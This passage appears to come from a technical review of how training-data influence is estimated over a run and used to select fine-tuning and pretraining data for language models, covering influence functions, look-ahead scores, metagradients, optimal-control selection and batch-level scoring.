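How wrong the one-step ranking gets depends on the curvature multiplied by the sum of all later learning rates. This product is 10 along $x$ and 0.1 along $y$. If it is well below 1 in every direction that matters, the brackets have little effect and the one-step ranking still holds. A short run at a low learning rate may meet this condition, although it also changes the model less.

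TracIn leaves the brackets out. Schioppa and colleagues derive the missing term for the case where an example gets a little extra weight throughout training. Let $D_t$ be the rate at which the parameters at step $t$ change with that weight. Then

$$D_T = -\sum_{t<T} \eta_t\, g_z(\theta_t) \;-\; \sum_{t<T} \eta_t H_t D_t .$$

TracIn has only the first sum. Schioppa and colleagues point out that this sum is the same whatever the order of the steps. Selection methods that add up scores along a run mostly still omit the second sum, because carrying a disturbance through every later curvature matrix takes too much computation, as *Let the Target Select for Itself* (2026) notes.

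Influence functions include curvature but not the time at which an example appeared in training. Wang and colleagues prove that the formula becomes the influence function if we average over every step at which $z$ might have appeared, hold the learning rate constant, and assume the model had its final parameters and curvature throughout training. An influence function therefore gives two copies of an example the same score, even if one came at the first step and the other at the last.

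### Similar examples that come later

Everything in the formula except the target gradient depends only on the training run. Wang and colleagues call this part the data value embedding of $z$, written $E(z)$ here. Once a developer has computed $E(z)$, scoring $z$ against any target takes a single inner product with that target's gradient.

To compute it, they approximate the curvature of a batch by a sum over its examples, in which each example contributes its gradient multiplied by itself (the Gauss–Newton approximation). The brackets then expand into

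$$E(z) = \eta_s g_z - \eta_s \sum_{z' \text{ after } z} (g_{z'} \cdot g_z)\, E(z').$$

The first term is the original effect of training on $z$. Each later example $z'$ reduces this effect if its gradient points in a similar direction to that of $z$, and the closer the match, the larger the reduction. Suppose training repeats $z$, its gradient stays constant, and $\eta\, g_z \cdot g_z = 0.2$. After one repeat, 80% of the original effect remains, and after ten, 11% remains. Wang and colleagues give the example of an early text on quantum computing, which loses most of its influence if many similar texts follow but keeps it if few do.

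Using too short a horizon and scoring examples in isolation therefore partly overlap as causes, because a one-step score ignores, among other things, the similar examples that appear later in training. Accounting for them is difficult in practice because an example's value then depends on the rest of the data, which the selector has not yet chosen.

During training, Wang and colleagues store a compressed gradient for every example. They then compute the embeddings backwards, from the last step to the first. At the last step, the embedding is the learning rate times the gradient. For earlier steps, they keep one running matrix that accumulates the effect of all later steps. For Pythia-410M, a small open language model, this was more than 15 times as fast as the fastest implementation of influence functions.

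They checked the predicted effects by retraining small networks on handwritten digits. For a convolutional network and 100 randomly chosen images, the predicted and true effects had a rank correlation of 0.82 when they removed an image from one epoch, and 0.68 when they removed it from all ten. The first test is fairly easy because they removed the image from the last epoch, so few training steps followed. Still, on a similar small network trained for just as long, predictions from influence functions had almost no correlation with the true effects.

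Selecting data by these scores also worked better in one small test. Wang and colleagues trained an image classifier on the top-scoring 40% of 1,000 photographs, a tenth of which were mislabelled. It reached 51.8% accuracy, compared with 46.1% for random choice and 45.0% for influence functions. They attribute this partly to similar images getting different scores when they appear at different points in training, which keeps the selection varied. But each image appeared in all 50 epochs, so the order probably had little effect.

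The method has two weaknesses as a guide to language models. The Gauss–Newton approximation has no negative curvature, so at ordinary learning rates it can represent a disturbance that shrinks but not one that grows. The formula also assumes plain gradient descent. With AdamW, the usual optimizer, an example changes the optimizer's running averages as well as the parameters, and later steps act on both changes. *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW* (2026) tracks both changes together, as does the AdamW version of the formula by Deng and colleagues.

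### Three periods in pretraining

Wang and colleagues used their embeddings to study when in a training run data matters most. They trained Pythia-410M from scratch on 1% of the Pile, a large text collection, and measured each batch's average influence on the final loss. Influence was very high at the start, stayed low for a long stretch, and then rose gradually until the end.

The formula accounts for this shape. Early gradients are large and soon become much smaller, so early examples change the model a lot and later steps undo relatively little of that change. In the middle, gradients are smaller and change slowly, and most of the run remains to reduce an example's effect. Near the end, few steps remain to do so. Wang and colleagues distinguish this decline from forgetting, because later data reduces an example's influence most when it resembles that example.

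The curve exaggerates the actual contribution of batches in the first period because it shows each batch's influence divided by its learning rate, which was still rising from near zero over the first 2,000 steps.

A data-selection experiment gives better evidence. At each step, the selector drew twice as many examples as it needed and kept the half whose gradients best matched those of a small validation batch. Selecting this way only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 gave 96% of the improvement from selecting throughout. Selecting only in the first 2,000 steps, less than 4% of the run, gave about half the improvement. Every version of the run went through the whole dataset, so the experiment tested the order of the data more than its content.

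The pattern of late examples counting most may not carry over to alignment fine-tuning, which starts from a trained model. When Wang and colleagues continued training a pretrained GPT-2 on the Pile, the rise at the end did not appear. It did appear when they trained the same model for three epochs on a much smaller collection of Wikipedia text, probably because the model had begun to overfit.

A different measure puts the important period elsewhere. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, score an example by how far its update moves the model towards the parameters it will have at the end of the run. If $\Delta$ is the update, the squared distance to the final parameters $\theta_T$ falls by

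$$2\,\Delta \cdot (\theta_T - \theta_t) - \lVert \Delta \rVert^2 .$$

In Pythia-1.4B, the average contribution peaked around step 40,000 of 143,000. In the last part of training, 8 to 10% of examples moved the model away from where it would finish, compared with at most about 1% in the first half.

These findings don't strictly contradict each other. Nishida and colleagues did not divide by the learning rate, they studied a far longer run, and distance between parameters is a different measure from loss. Like TracIn, their score ignores how later steps change an update. In the two-candidate example, it would rate A and B almost equally (0.19 and 0.18), although only B's effect lasts.

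They also found that the kind of data that contributes most changes during training, which is more relevant to selection. Literary text was better aligned with the final parameters early in training, while science and computing text was better aligned later. This shift was broadly consistent across 18 configurations that varied in model size, initialisation and data order. The early result is less certain because the estimate relies on saved checkpoints. On the smallest model, the estimate's correlation with the exact value was 0.62 near step 1,000 and 0.95 near step 100,000.

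Training in separate stages lengthens the horizon further. *Multi-Stage Influence Function* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2020) extended influence functions to estimate how a pretraining example affects predictions after fine-tuning. The result of fine-tuning a neural network depends on the starting parameters, so the paper modelled fine-tuning as a search that stays close to the pretrained parameters. If the fine-tuning loss were strongly convex and training ran to its minimum, the starting parameters would not matter and pretraining data would have no effect. A pretraining example's influence on the final model depended heavily on how similar the two tasks were and how much fine-tuning data there was.

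### Influence that changes sign

So far, the later steps have mostly weakened an example's effect. An example can also help with something at one stage of training and harm it at another.

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, show an example's effect reversing during training in a two-layer linear network, which is small enough to analyse exactly. The network learns the features of eight living things, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. Such a network learns broad distinctions before narrow ones, separating animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. While it is learning what animals have in common, training on the dog improves its predictions for the sparrow. Once it starts to separate mammals from birds, training on the dog makes those predictions worse, because it shifts the shared representation towards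 fur and away from feathers. Retraining without the dog confirmed the pattern.

They also removed the dog for 100 epochs at a time, starting at different points in a run of 10,000, and measured the loss on the cat during each gap. Removing the dog raised the loss most at around epoch 3,000 and lowered it most at around epoch 6,000. For the sparrow, the largest effects came earlier.

Their explanation draws on a Bayesian version of influence. One samples many parameter settings near a checkpoint and measures how the losses on two examples vary together. If the losses tend to fall together, each example helps the other. Now suppose the model is halfway through a transition, so that a share $\pi$ of the samples has already made a new distinction and the rest has not. This adds a term to the covariance,

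$$\pi(1-\pi)(a_i - b_i)(a_j - b_j),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the average losses on examples $i$ and $j$ before and after the transition. The term is largest at $\pi = \tfrac{1}{2}$, so influence should peak in the middle of a transition, and most sharply for the examples whose loss the transition changes most. If one loss falls and the other rises, the term is negative and can reverse the overall sign.

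Lee and colleagues measured how classes of tokens influenced each other in Pythia language models. Opening and closing brackets helped each other very early in training, but soon began to hinder each other as the model learned to tell them apart. Tokens that continue a sequence repeated from earlier in the text influenced one another increasingly from about step 128 until about step 30,000, and less after that. Other researchers had seen Pythia models acquire the circuit for copying repeated sequences during the same period of growth. The bracket result comes only from measurements at successive checkpoints, but for the copying circuit there is also evidence from an intervention. In a small model, giving repeated sequences extra weight just as the circuit began to form sped up its formation significantly more than giving them extra weight beforehand.

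A one-step score computed at one checkpoint can have the wrong sign for another. TracIn adds up scores over many checkpoints, but Lee and colleagues warn that help at one stage and harm at another may cancel in the sum, hiding an example that mattered a great deal at both. That loses information for someone who wants to understand how a model learned a behaviour. But a developer choosing data for a run with random order mostly wants the total, and would care about the stages only if they could choose when the model sees each example.

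The toy experiments measured the loss while the dog was missing, or at each moment along the way, so they concern changes in short-term effects. They do not show how often an example that helps at first leaves the *finished* model worse on the same target. Abrupt transitions of this sort also come from training a network from scratch, and it is not known whether any occur in a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

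### Why predictions lose accuracy

Even a score that includes every bracket rests on an assumption, which is that removing or reweighting an example shifts the final parameters in proportion to the change in weight. Schioppa and colleagues argue that this is the assumption that fails. They prove that if an example's weight changes by $\epsilon$, the distance between the two runs after $T$ steps is at most

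$$C\epsilon\, S\left(1 + e^{2AS}\right),$$

where $S$ is the sum of the learning rates so far, $C$ reflects how strongly the example pushes, and $A$ limits how fast the loss and its gradient can change. The exponential makes this a very pessimistic bound. It would not matter much if real runs stayed far below it.

Schioppa and colleagues took two models partway through training: an image classifier and BERT, a 2018 language model they were fine-tuning to classify film reviews. They continued training each model twice, with identical batches and random numbers, but gave 16 examples extra weight in one run. The distance between the runs grew exponentially with the total learning rate (the sum of the learning rates at each step), fast at first and then more slowly. In BERT's slower phase, the logarithm of the distance rose by 30 to 130 per unit of total learning rate. At that pace, 1,000 steps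 at a learning rate of 0.00002, a total of 0.02, would multiply the distance by about 2 to 13.

In the quadratic example, the effect of candidate A's one step died away exactly as the formula predicted. In these networks, the difference between the runs grew instead, and it became harder to tell how it would change any given prediction.

In a second experiment, Schioppa and colleagues measured how quickly influence scores become less predictive as training continues. They reduced the weight of 32 training examples, one at a time, and compared the change in loss on 16 test examples with the scores from the starting checkpoint. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps and then dropped rapidly to around zero. For the image classifier, it was lower from the start and declined steadily. Adjusting the scores for BERT's optimizer made them worse, which is a little surprising because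 the Adam correction seemed to matter a lot in LESS.

The experiment tested scores from TracIn and influence functions, both of which lack the brackets for the actual run, so it doesn't rule out that other scores could predict effects beyond a few steps. Some of the lost accuracy may come from that omission and some from the failure of the proportional assumption, and the results do not separate the two. Wang and colleagues prove that the error of the full formula stays bounded however long training lasts, provided the learning rate is low enough for the length of the run and some simplifying assumptions hold. Their retraining tests support this for small networks, but neither paper tests the full formula against retraining on a language model.

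Schioppa and colleagues recommend using influence scores for short interventions. To correct a wrong prediction, they found the training examples most responsible for it, relabelled them, and trained on them for at most 50 steps. With BERT, this corrected far more errors than doing the same with random examples of the same class. With the image classifier, where the scores had predicted less well, the success rate improved by only about 2%.

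### How quickly scores go stale

If a score is good for only a limited number of steps, a selector can recompute it during training. How often it must do so depends on how fast the ranking of examples changes. Su and colleagues measured this for LESS-style scores during fine-tuning and found that rankings 40 steps apart agree closely. This seems hard to reconcile with influence that peaks and then reverses.

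The difference is smaller for longer gaps and earlier starting points. The table shows the share of the correct top tenth of examples that could still be found using training gradients from an earlier step.

| Model | Gradients from step | Used at step | Share of the top tenth found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 40 | 80 | 63% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40 | 120 | 60% |
| Qwen3-4B | 80 | 120 | 86% |
| Qwen3-4B | 80 | 160 | 74% |
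| Qwen3-4B | 80 | 320 | 69% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40 | 120 | 77% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 80 | 120 | 89% |

Scores from early in fine-tuning become outdated much faster than later ones, at least for the Qwen model. For scores from step 80, most of the decline happens within the next 80 steps, and the following 160 add little. The rank correlation over the whole pool understates this decline, since it was still 0.91 for the first row, where the old gradients missed more than a third of the examples that should have been selected.

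The learning rate is probably part of the reason for the stability. In the runs that end at step 120, it followed a linear schedule over 132 steps. If it fell to zero at the end, as is usual, it was at about 40% of its peak by step 80 and 10% by step 120, so the parameters could not change much. The rows for steps 160 and 320 come from a run three times as long, in which the learning rate fell more slowly.

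Recomputing a fraction of the gradients fixes most of the staleness. Su and colleagues refreshed only the 30% of candidates that ranked highest under the old scores. With gradients from step 80, this recovered the entire top tenth of candidates at step 120 in all seven settings they tried, and 98% of it at step 320. Comparing old and new scores on the refreshed candidates also helps detect when the old scores have become unreliable, without computing more gradients.

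These measurements make it unlikely that one-step rankings reverse every few dozen steps of fine-tuning. The reversals that Lee and colleagues and Nishida and colleagues report happened in models learning from scratch, and most took far longer. A developer can therefore keep a one-step ranking reasonably current by refreshing the scores occasionally.

Even with a fresh target gradient at every step, the one-step score measures an example's effect only one step ahead. In the two-candidate example, it still ranks A above B for the first 22 steps, although training on B at any of those steps would have reduced the loss at step 100 millions of times more than training on A.

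## Scoring examples several steps or a whole run ahead

Several methods extend a one-step score to cover later steps, from two or three up to the rest of the run. This reduces short-horizon bias, but each extra step takes more computation and adds error to the estimate. Past some point, the added error can make the ranking of examples worse than it would be with a shorter horizon.

### Looking K steps ahead

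Deng and colleagues express the horizon as a single number, $K$. At each training step, their selector draws a random batch of candidates and estimates how much training on each one now would lower the target loss $K$ steps later. The model trains on the best-scoring part of the batch, often half, and the selector draws new candidates. The score is

$$s_K(z) = g_V(\theta_t) \cdot \delta_K(z),$$

where $\delta_K(z)$ is the estimated gap, $K$ steps after the current one, between a run that skips $z$ and the run that uses it. A positive score means that skipping $z$ would raise the target loss. With $K = 0$, this is the one-step rule, from which GREATS also starts. If $K$ covers all the remaining steps, the score approximates the trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect.

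The score uses the current target gradient because the one $K$ steps from now is not yet available. In the earlier two-candidate example, B should overtake A once 12 ordinary steps follow, but with the target gradient held fixed it does so only at $K = 23$. The gap also depends on the next $K$ training batches, which the selector has not drawn yet, and the published pseudo-code does not specify what to use in their place.

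Computing the gap correctly for AdamW requires tracking its running averages of the gradient, $m$, and the squared gradient, $v$. Each step is roughly $m/\sqrt{v}$, and skipping an example changes both averages. At the usual setting, only a tenth of the example's gradient acts on the parameters through $m$ in the first step, and the rest acts over later steps. The changed parameters also change each later gradient, which changes both averages again.

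AdamW-influence, the method of Deng and colleagues, tracks changes in the parameters together with changes in $m$ and $v$. To first order, the three changes after a step are a linear function of the three before it, so a matrix can carry them forward as the factors $(I - \eta H)$ do for plain gradient descent. This takes about three times the memory and computation of the plain version. For language models, Deng and colleagues run the calculation on small random subsets of the parameters and average the results. The usual compression by random projection does not work here, because AdamW divides each parameter's step by its own $\sqrt{v}$.

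They checked these scores against retraining, and the table gives the rank correlations for runs that used AdamW.

| Model and training data | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | Formula for plain gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, digits | 0.001 | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| Small network, digits | 0.00001 | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.842 | 0.480 |
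| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000002 | 0.342 | 0.197 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.665 | 0.330 |

Each formula works when it describes the optimizer used in training, and neither is better in general. AdamW-influence's advantage reversed when training used plain gradient descent. On the digits, at a learning rate of 0.001, the plain formula reached 0.707 and AdamW-influence only 0.047.

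The Llama results are less encouraging. That run took only 64 steps, with 512 examples in batches of eight, and the highest learning rate was close to the peak of 0.000005 that Humane and colleagues used for fine-tuning. Even over so short a run, the best available whole-run score had a rank correlation of about 0.3 with the truth at that realistic learning rate. The correlation may be low partly because so few of the model's parameters were used, and it was estimated from 50 training examples.

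### Why the estimate gets worse

The formula assumes that each later gradient changes in proportion to the gap. For a gap $\delta$, the true change also contains terms of order $\delta^2$, which the formula drops. Each step therefore adds an error roughly proportional to the learning rate times the squared size of the gap, and AdamW adds a second term of the same order. Later steps carry these errors forward along with the gap. The total error depends mainly on the learning rate and how many steps remain.

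Both effects appear in the GPT-2 runs. Doubling the training data raised the number of steps from 48 to 96. The correlation fell from 0.672 to 0.327 at a learning rate of 0.0001, but only from 0.810 to 0.785 at 0.00001. In the networks trained on digits, the scores ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly when very few steps remained, at all three learning rates tested.

Deng and colleagues also derive an estimate of each example's error that needs no retraining. On the digits, its rank correlation with the actual error was between 0.83 and 0.89. A selector could use it to discount the scores most likely to be wrong, but their selection experiments choose $K$ by validation performance instead.

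### Short look-ahead against whole-run scoring

Those experiments compare short look-ahead with whole-run scoring, which involves training a model once, scoring every example over the completed run, and then retraining from scratch on the best ones. Short or moderate look-ahead matched or beat whole-run scoring in all four settings. The best horizon was 10 steps for one digit classifier, 5 for another, and 2 for Llama 3.2-1B on each of two instruction datasets.

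In one of the Llama tests, the pool was 1% of Tulu 3 and the target set was 16 questions from a multilingual benchmark. The measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. When the selector kept half of each candidate batch, full fine-tuning (training every parameter) gave 1.886 with two-step look-ahead, 1.957 with whole-run scoring, and 2.152 with TracIn. LoRA gave 1.764 with two-step look-ahead and 1.868 with whole-run scoring. When the selector kept 80% of each batch, the differences shrank, and with full fine-tuning (1.933 against 1.939) they were well within the variation between runs.

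Using the formula for the wrong optimizer hurt results about as much as looking ahead the wrong number of steps. Two-step look-ahead with the formula for plain gradient descent scored 2.029 in the first comparison, which was worse than whole-run scoring with the right formula. With LoRA it scored 1.810, which was better than whole-run scoring with the right formula.

Deng and colleagues attribute the weakness of whole-run scoring to accumulated error, which is plausible given how badly the correlations fell in longer runs. But part of the difference between whole-run scoring and short look-ahead could come from a mismatch between the run used for scoring and the run being predicted. Short look-ahead scores each candidate on the model that is about to train on it, while whole-run scoring uses a reference run on different data, and the retrained model follows another path.

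A more direct test varied $K$ alone, over 2, 5, 10 and 25 steps, on the first digit classifier. The best $K$ was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001, and 25 at 0.0001. Smaller steps add less error, so looking further ahead remains worthwhile for longer. But the horizon grew only fivefold while the learning rate fell a hundredfold, so the best look-ahead covered *less* total movement of the parameters at the low rate. (The true optimum there may lie beyond 25, the longest horizon tried.)

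The values of $K$ start at 2, so the results don't show whether looking two steps ahead is better than looking one step ahead, which is the most important comparison here. There is also no random baseline, so the perplexities rank the scoring methods but don't show whether any of them is better than random selection.

### Exact gradients through training

One way to reduce the error is to compute the derivative exactly. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) treat the entire training run as a function from the weights on the training examples to the final target loss. The gradient of that function, the metagradient, is the rate at which the final loss would change with each example's weight. It accounts for the full curvature at every step and for the optimizer used.

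Automatic differentiation, the standard technique for computing gradients through a program, can produce this gradient by working backwards from the last training step. Each backward step needs the model and optimizer states from that point in training, and saving all of them would take terabytes of storage even for a toy model trained on digits. Engstrom and colleagues' algorithm, REPLAY, instead divides the run into $k$ segments, saves only the state at the start of each, and repeats training from there to recover the missing states, dividing the segments again as needed. For $T$ steps, it stores on the order of $k\log_k T$ states and runs training $1 + \log_k T$ times. With 1,024 steps and $k = 32$, it runs training three times and stores about 64 states. Differentiating through a training step also takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass.

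Even when computed exactly, the metagradient was often infinite or useless for improving the data in ordinary training setups. A gradient describes an infinitesimal change, but a selector adds or removes whole examples. If the final loss changes erratically as the weights change, the slope at the current weights predicts little about a change of that size. The loss may behave this way partly because nearly identical runs drift apart exponentially, as Schioppa and colleagues found.

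Engstrom and colleagues therefore first make training smoother. To measure smoothness, they train three times, shifting the inputs (pixel changes to some training images, in their case study) by the same small amount each time, and check whether each parameter keeps moving in the same direction. They then try changes to the training setup and keep those that raise this measure. For an image classifier, wider layers, smaller final outputs and a different placement of the normalisation layers all helped, though accuracy fell slightly. For Adam, they add a small constant inside the square root to keep the root from getting too close to zero. Smoother setups gave metagradients that were much more useful for optimisation.

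Selection then works as follows:

1. Start with a random selection and train a model on it.
2. Compute the metagradient for the weight of every example in the pool.
3. For a random fraction of the pool, add a copy of each example whose extra weight would lower the target loss, and remove a copy of each one whose extra weight would raise it.
4. Retrain on the new selection and repeat.

In the second step, Engstrom and colleagues vary the weights at a single late training step and use the result to estimate what an extra copy of an example would do throughout training. They used step 2,800 of 3,125 in the image–text experiment and a step 150 before the end for instruction data. They chose step 2,800 partly to keep training smooth. The method can differentiate through a whole run, but in both selection experiments it followed an example's effect through at most the last few hundred steps.

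Metagradient descent still performed well on DataComp-small, a competition to choose training data for an image–text model from a pool of 12.8 million pairs. The score is the average across 38 benchmarks. The method improved on the previous leader by about as much as that leader had improved on training without filtering, and it overtook the leader after a few updates to the selection.

The gains were smaller on instruction data. Engstrom and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B with LoRA, using data from the pool of 270,679 examples in the LESS experiments. The model scored 36.7% on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, compared with 35.2% for both LESS and the full pool. On MMLU it scored 42.5%, compared with 41.8% for LESS and 41.2% for the full pool. The 1.5-point difference on BBH is about 14 of 920 questions, roughly the sampling error of a single score. The MMLU gains are smaller but more reliable,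 because that test has 18,721 questions.

These runs also overfitted. The loss on the target examples kept falling faster than the loss on separate validation examples, which is unsurprising when a method adjusts 270,679 counts to suit 23 or 57 target examples. A more accurate estimate makes overfitting worse because the selector can fit the quirks of a small target set more closely.

A data-poisoning experiment gives better evidence that the gradients contain information about training. Engstrom and colleagues used metagradients to alter 1,000 of 40,000 training images, which lowered an image classifier's accuracy from 92% to 78%. The best earlier attack had lowered it by less than one point. The same images also reduced the accuracy of a classifier trained without the smoothing changes, from 92.8% to 82.6%. So data chosen for smooth training can also affect ordinary training, though less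 strongly.

### Selection as a control problem

An earlier method carries information back from later losses without repeatedly differentiating a finished run. *Data Selection via Optimal Control for Language Models* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses optimal control, the theory of steering a system that changes over time. It treats the model's parameters as the system and the weights on the training examples as the controls. The goal is to minimise the target loss summed over all training steps.

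The central quantity is a vector $\lambda$, computed from the end of training backwards:

$$\lambda_T = g_V(\theta_T), \qquad \lambda_t = g_V(\theta_t) + (I - \eta H_t)\,\lambda_{t+1}.$$

At each step, $\lambda$ combines the target gradient at that moment with everything carried back from later steps. The bracket is the same one that shrinks or enlarges an example's effect in the leave-one-out formula. An example's score is the inner product of its gradient with this vector, added up over the run:

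$$\text{score}(z) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \lambda_{t+1} \cdot g_z(\theta_t).$$

Minimising the total loss over the run rewards early gains as well as lasting ones. In the two-candidate example, A's gain summed from the first step to 100 steps later is 0.53, and B's is 0.92. B's total is larger by less than a factor of two, even though its effect on the final loss is millions of times larger. B's total overtakes A's after 55 steps instead of 12. This objective suits someone who wants a model to learn quickly and may stop training at any point. For a run of fixed length, it keeps some of the preference for quick gains that a longer horizon should remove.

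Solving these equations for a large model would require repeated full training runs, so Gu and colleagues approximated almost everything. They used a 160-million-parameter stand-in model and a sample of 160,000 texts. From each of five checkpoints, they trained the stand-in for 100 steps, computed $\lambda$ backwards, and updated the texts' weights once. They averaged the five sets of scores and trained another small model to predict a text's score from its content. They used that model to score the full corpus of 125 billion tokens and kept 40%, with some randomness for variety. Because the texts' weights start equal and change only once, the method is in practice a look-ahead score with a horizon of at most 100 steps.

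A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the selected data averaged 51.0 over nine benchmarks, compared with 49.3 for one trained on unselected data from the same corpus. A 1.7-billion-parameter model reached the same average accuracy as one trained on unselected data, with half the training computation. Selecting the data took about a ninth of the computation needed to pretrain a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and the selected data can be used to train many models.

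One of their comparisons isolates the horizon, which few other experiments do. They repeated the selection with one look-ahead step instead of 100 and pretrained a 160-million-parameter model on each result. Unselected data gave an average of 43.2, one step gave 44.6, and 100 steps gave 45.0, so the short-sighted version achieved over three-quarters of the improvement. The choice of checkpoints mattered more, since the same 100-step method gave only 43.4 when its checkpoints came from the second half of the stand-in's training. The model that predicted the scores was also slightly less accurate on the 100-step scores (a correlation of 0.52, against 0.54 for the one-step scores), so prediction error may have hidden some of the benefit of the longer horizon.

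Gu and colleagues also derived a version for Adam, but it gave no substantial improvement in pilot experiments. Optimizer mismatch had a large effect in Deng and colleagues' tests, but Gu and colleagues' stand-in model took its 100 steps with plain gradient descent, so the simpler formula correctly described those steps. The mismatch was between those steps and the eventual pretraining run, which they already only approximated in several other ways.

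### How far ahead is worth looking

A score with horizon $K$ has two kinds of error. It leaves out what happens after $K$ steps (short-horizon bias), and it gets some of the first $K$ steps wrong. As $K$ grows, the first error usually falls and the second rises. Das and colleagues' result for data mixing involves a related trade-off, since a longer horizon allows fewer updates within a fixed budget. In both cases, the best horizon lies between one step and the whole run.

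Recent methods that differentiate through training mostly cover only a few steps. *DataRater* (2025) trains a model to score data by differentiating through two updates. Even with two, it averages over several models at different stages of training to keep the gradient stable. *Scalable, Transferable Meta-network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss* (Du, Li and Yang, 2026) reports that a later version of *DataRater* reached eight steps using 64 of Google's TPU processors. *NoiseRater* (2026), which scores the random noise used to train image generators, needed about three more GPU-hours for each added step. It worked with five steps, but with seven its scorer failed to learn a useful ranking in the time allowed. The researchers attribute this to the instability of gradients taken through many steps, though they did not retune the scorer's learning rate for seven steps.

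Longer windows are feasible for smaller models. *GUILD* (2026) uses metagradients to decide which demonstrations to collect for imitation learning, where a system learns by copying them. It differentiates through 50 to 100 steps, and each round takes 10 to 15 minutes on four A5000 GPUs. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) divides the training run into segments instead of differentiating through all of it at once.

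Another approach avoids following the steps altogether. Du and colleagues train one model on the training data alone, with parameters $\theta_U$, and another on the training data plus the target set, with parameters $\theta_W$. They score each example by how much lower its loss is in the second model:

$$\Delta_z = \ell_z(\theta_U) - \ell_z(\theta_W).$$

Here $\ell_z$ is the loss on example $z$. If the second model gives the training loss a large weight $\alpha$ relative to the target loss, its minimum lies close to that of the first, at a distance of about $-\tfrac{1}{\alpha}H^{-1}g_V$. The score is then approximately

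$$\Delta_z \approx \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\, g_V^{\top} H^{-1} g_z ,$$

which ranks examples exactly as the influence function does, and under the same assumptions, without anyone having to invert the curvature matrix. A small model then learns to predict these scores, so that Du and colleagues can apply them to data that neither large model has seen.

### Loss, task scores and safety

None of the main tests of longer horizons measured refusals, honesty or any other safety behaviour. Deng and colleagues measured perplexity and classification error, Engstrom and colleagues measured benchmark accuracy, and Gu and colleagues measured benchmark accuracy and loss. A developer can use a safety target set with any of these methods, but a longer horizon would not correct a wrong target. In *The Long-Term Effects of Data Selection in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Zeng and Yang (2026) propose adding separate terms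 for coverage and later adaptability to the immediate score instead of looking further ahead.

Some methods that select training examples by optimising the outcome of training have been tested for safety. *SEAL* (2024) learns which fine-tuning examples to keep so that a model stays safe, and it outperformed several other methods across different models. To reduce computation, it replaces differentiation through training with a penalty that needs only one backward pass per update. According to Du and colleagues, this substitution noticeably reduces performance. Their own method also transferred to new datasets and larger models in safety experiments. Both results are evidence that a selector can optimise for safety directly. Neither study compares different horizons, so they don't show whether looking further ahead would have preserved more refusals than a one-step score.

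## Why the best single examples need not make the best set

A selection method can account for effects many training steps ahead and still score each example separately, as the look-ahead method of Deng and colleagues does with the candidates in a batch. *GREATS*, by Wang, Wu and colleagues, also selects from a fresh batch at every training step, but it scores sets of examples.

### A score for a whole batch

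The score of a subset $S$ is the fall in the target loss after one step on all of $S$. Write $H$ for the curvature of the target loss. Expanding the loss to second order gives

$$U(S) \approx \eta \sum_{i\in S} g_V\cdot g_i \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 \Big(\sum_{i\in S} g_i\Big)^{\!\top} H \Big(\sum_{i\in S} g_i\Big).$$

The leading sum is the total of the one-step scores, and the rest is a penalty for overlap. When expanded, the penalty contains a term $\eta^2 g_i^{\top} H g_j$ for every pair of examples. This term is positive when the two gradients point the same way, because the combined step then overshoots.

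Suppose the learning rate is 1, $H$ is the identity matrix, and the target gradient is $(1, 1)$. The pool holds two copies of an example with gradient $(0.9, 0)$ and one example with gradient $(0, 0.8)$.

| Training set | Sum of one-step gains | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.495 |
| The other example | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Both copies | 1.8 | 1.62 | 0.18 |
| One copy and the other example | 1.7 | 0.725 | 0.975 |

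A selector that picks the two examples with the highest individual scores ends up with both copies. Training on both gives 0.18, which is less than either copy gives alone. Training on the mixed pair gives more than five times as much as training on both copies.

GREATS avoids this by building its subset greedily. It keeps adding the candidate with the highest value of

$$\eta\, g_V\cdot g_i - \eta^2 g_i^{\top} H \sum_{j\in S} g_j ,$$

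where $S$ is what it has chosen so far. In the example it takes one copy first, at 0.9. The other copy's value then drops to 0.09, while the remaining example stays at 0.8 and comes next. The rule is not exact, because it leaves out the part of the penalty that comes from an example's own gradient. Adding the second copy would really have changed the score by −0.315.

Wang and colleagues also replace $H$ with the identity matrix in practice to save computation. They compute the inner products between examples without storing each example's full gradient, so a step takes about as long as in ordinary training. On GPT-2, including the overlap term brought the predicted change in loss for random subsets closer to the actual change.

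The numbers in the table depend on a large step. The penalty grows with the square of the learning rate while the gains grow linearly, so below a rate of about 0.11 the two copies beat the mixed pair. Overlap therefore matters little within one small step, unless the curvature is high, but it matters over a run. If the gradients stayed the same, a hundred steps at a rate of 0.01 would move the parameters as far as one step at a rate of 1, and training only on the copies would again waste most of the effort. A selector that fixes its data before training needs a much larger penalty than a one-step calculation suggests. This problem affects GREATS less because it recomputes the target gradient at every step, and that gradient shrinks in directions the model has already learned.

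### Examples that help only together

Overlap makes a set worth less than the sum of its parts, but a set can be worth more when its examples cancel each other's harmful effects. If the target gradient is changed to $(1, 0)$, two examples with gradients $(0.5, 2)$ and $(0.5, -2)$ each score $0.5 - 2.125 = -1.625$ alone, because the large step along the second parameter raises the target loss. Together, those steps cancel and the pair scores 0.5. A greedy selector that uses the exact score picks neither, because adding either one first looks harmful.

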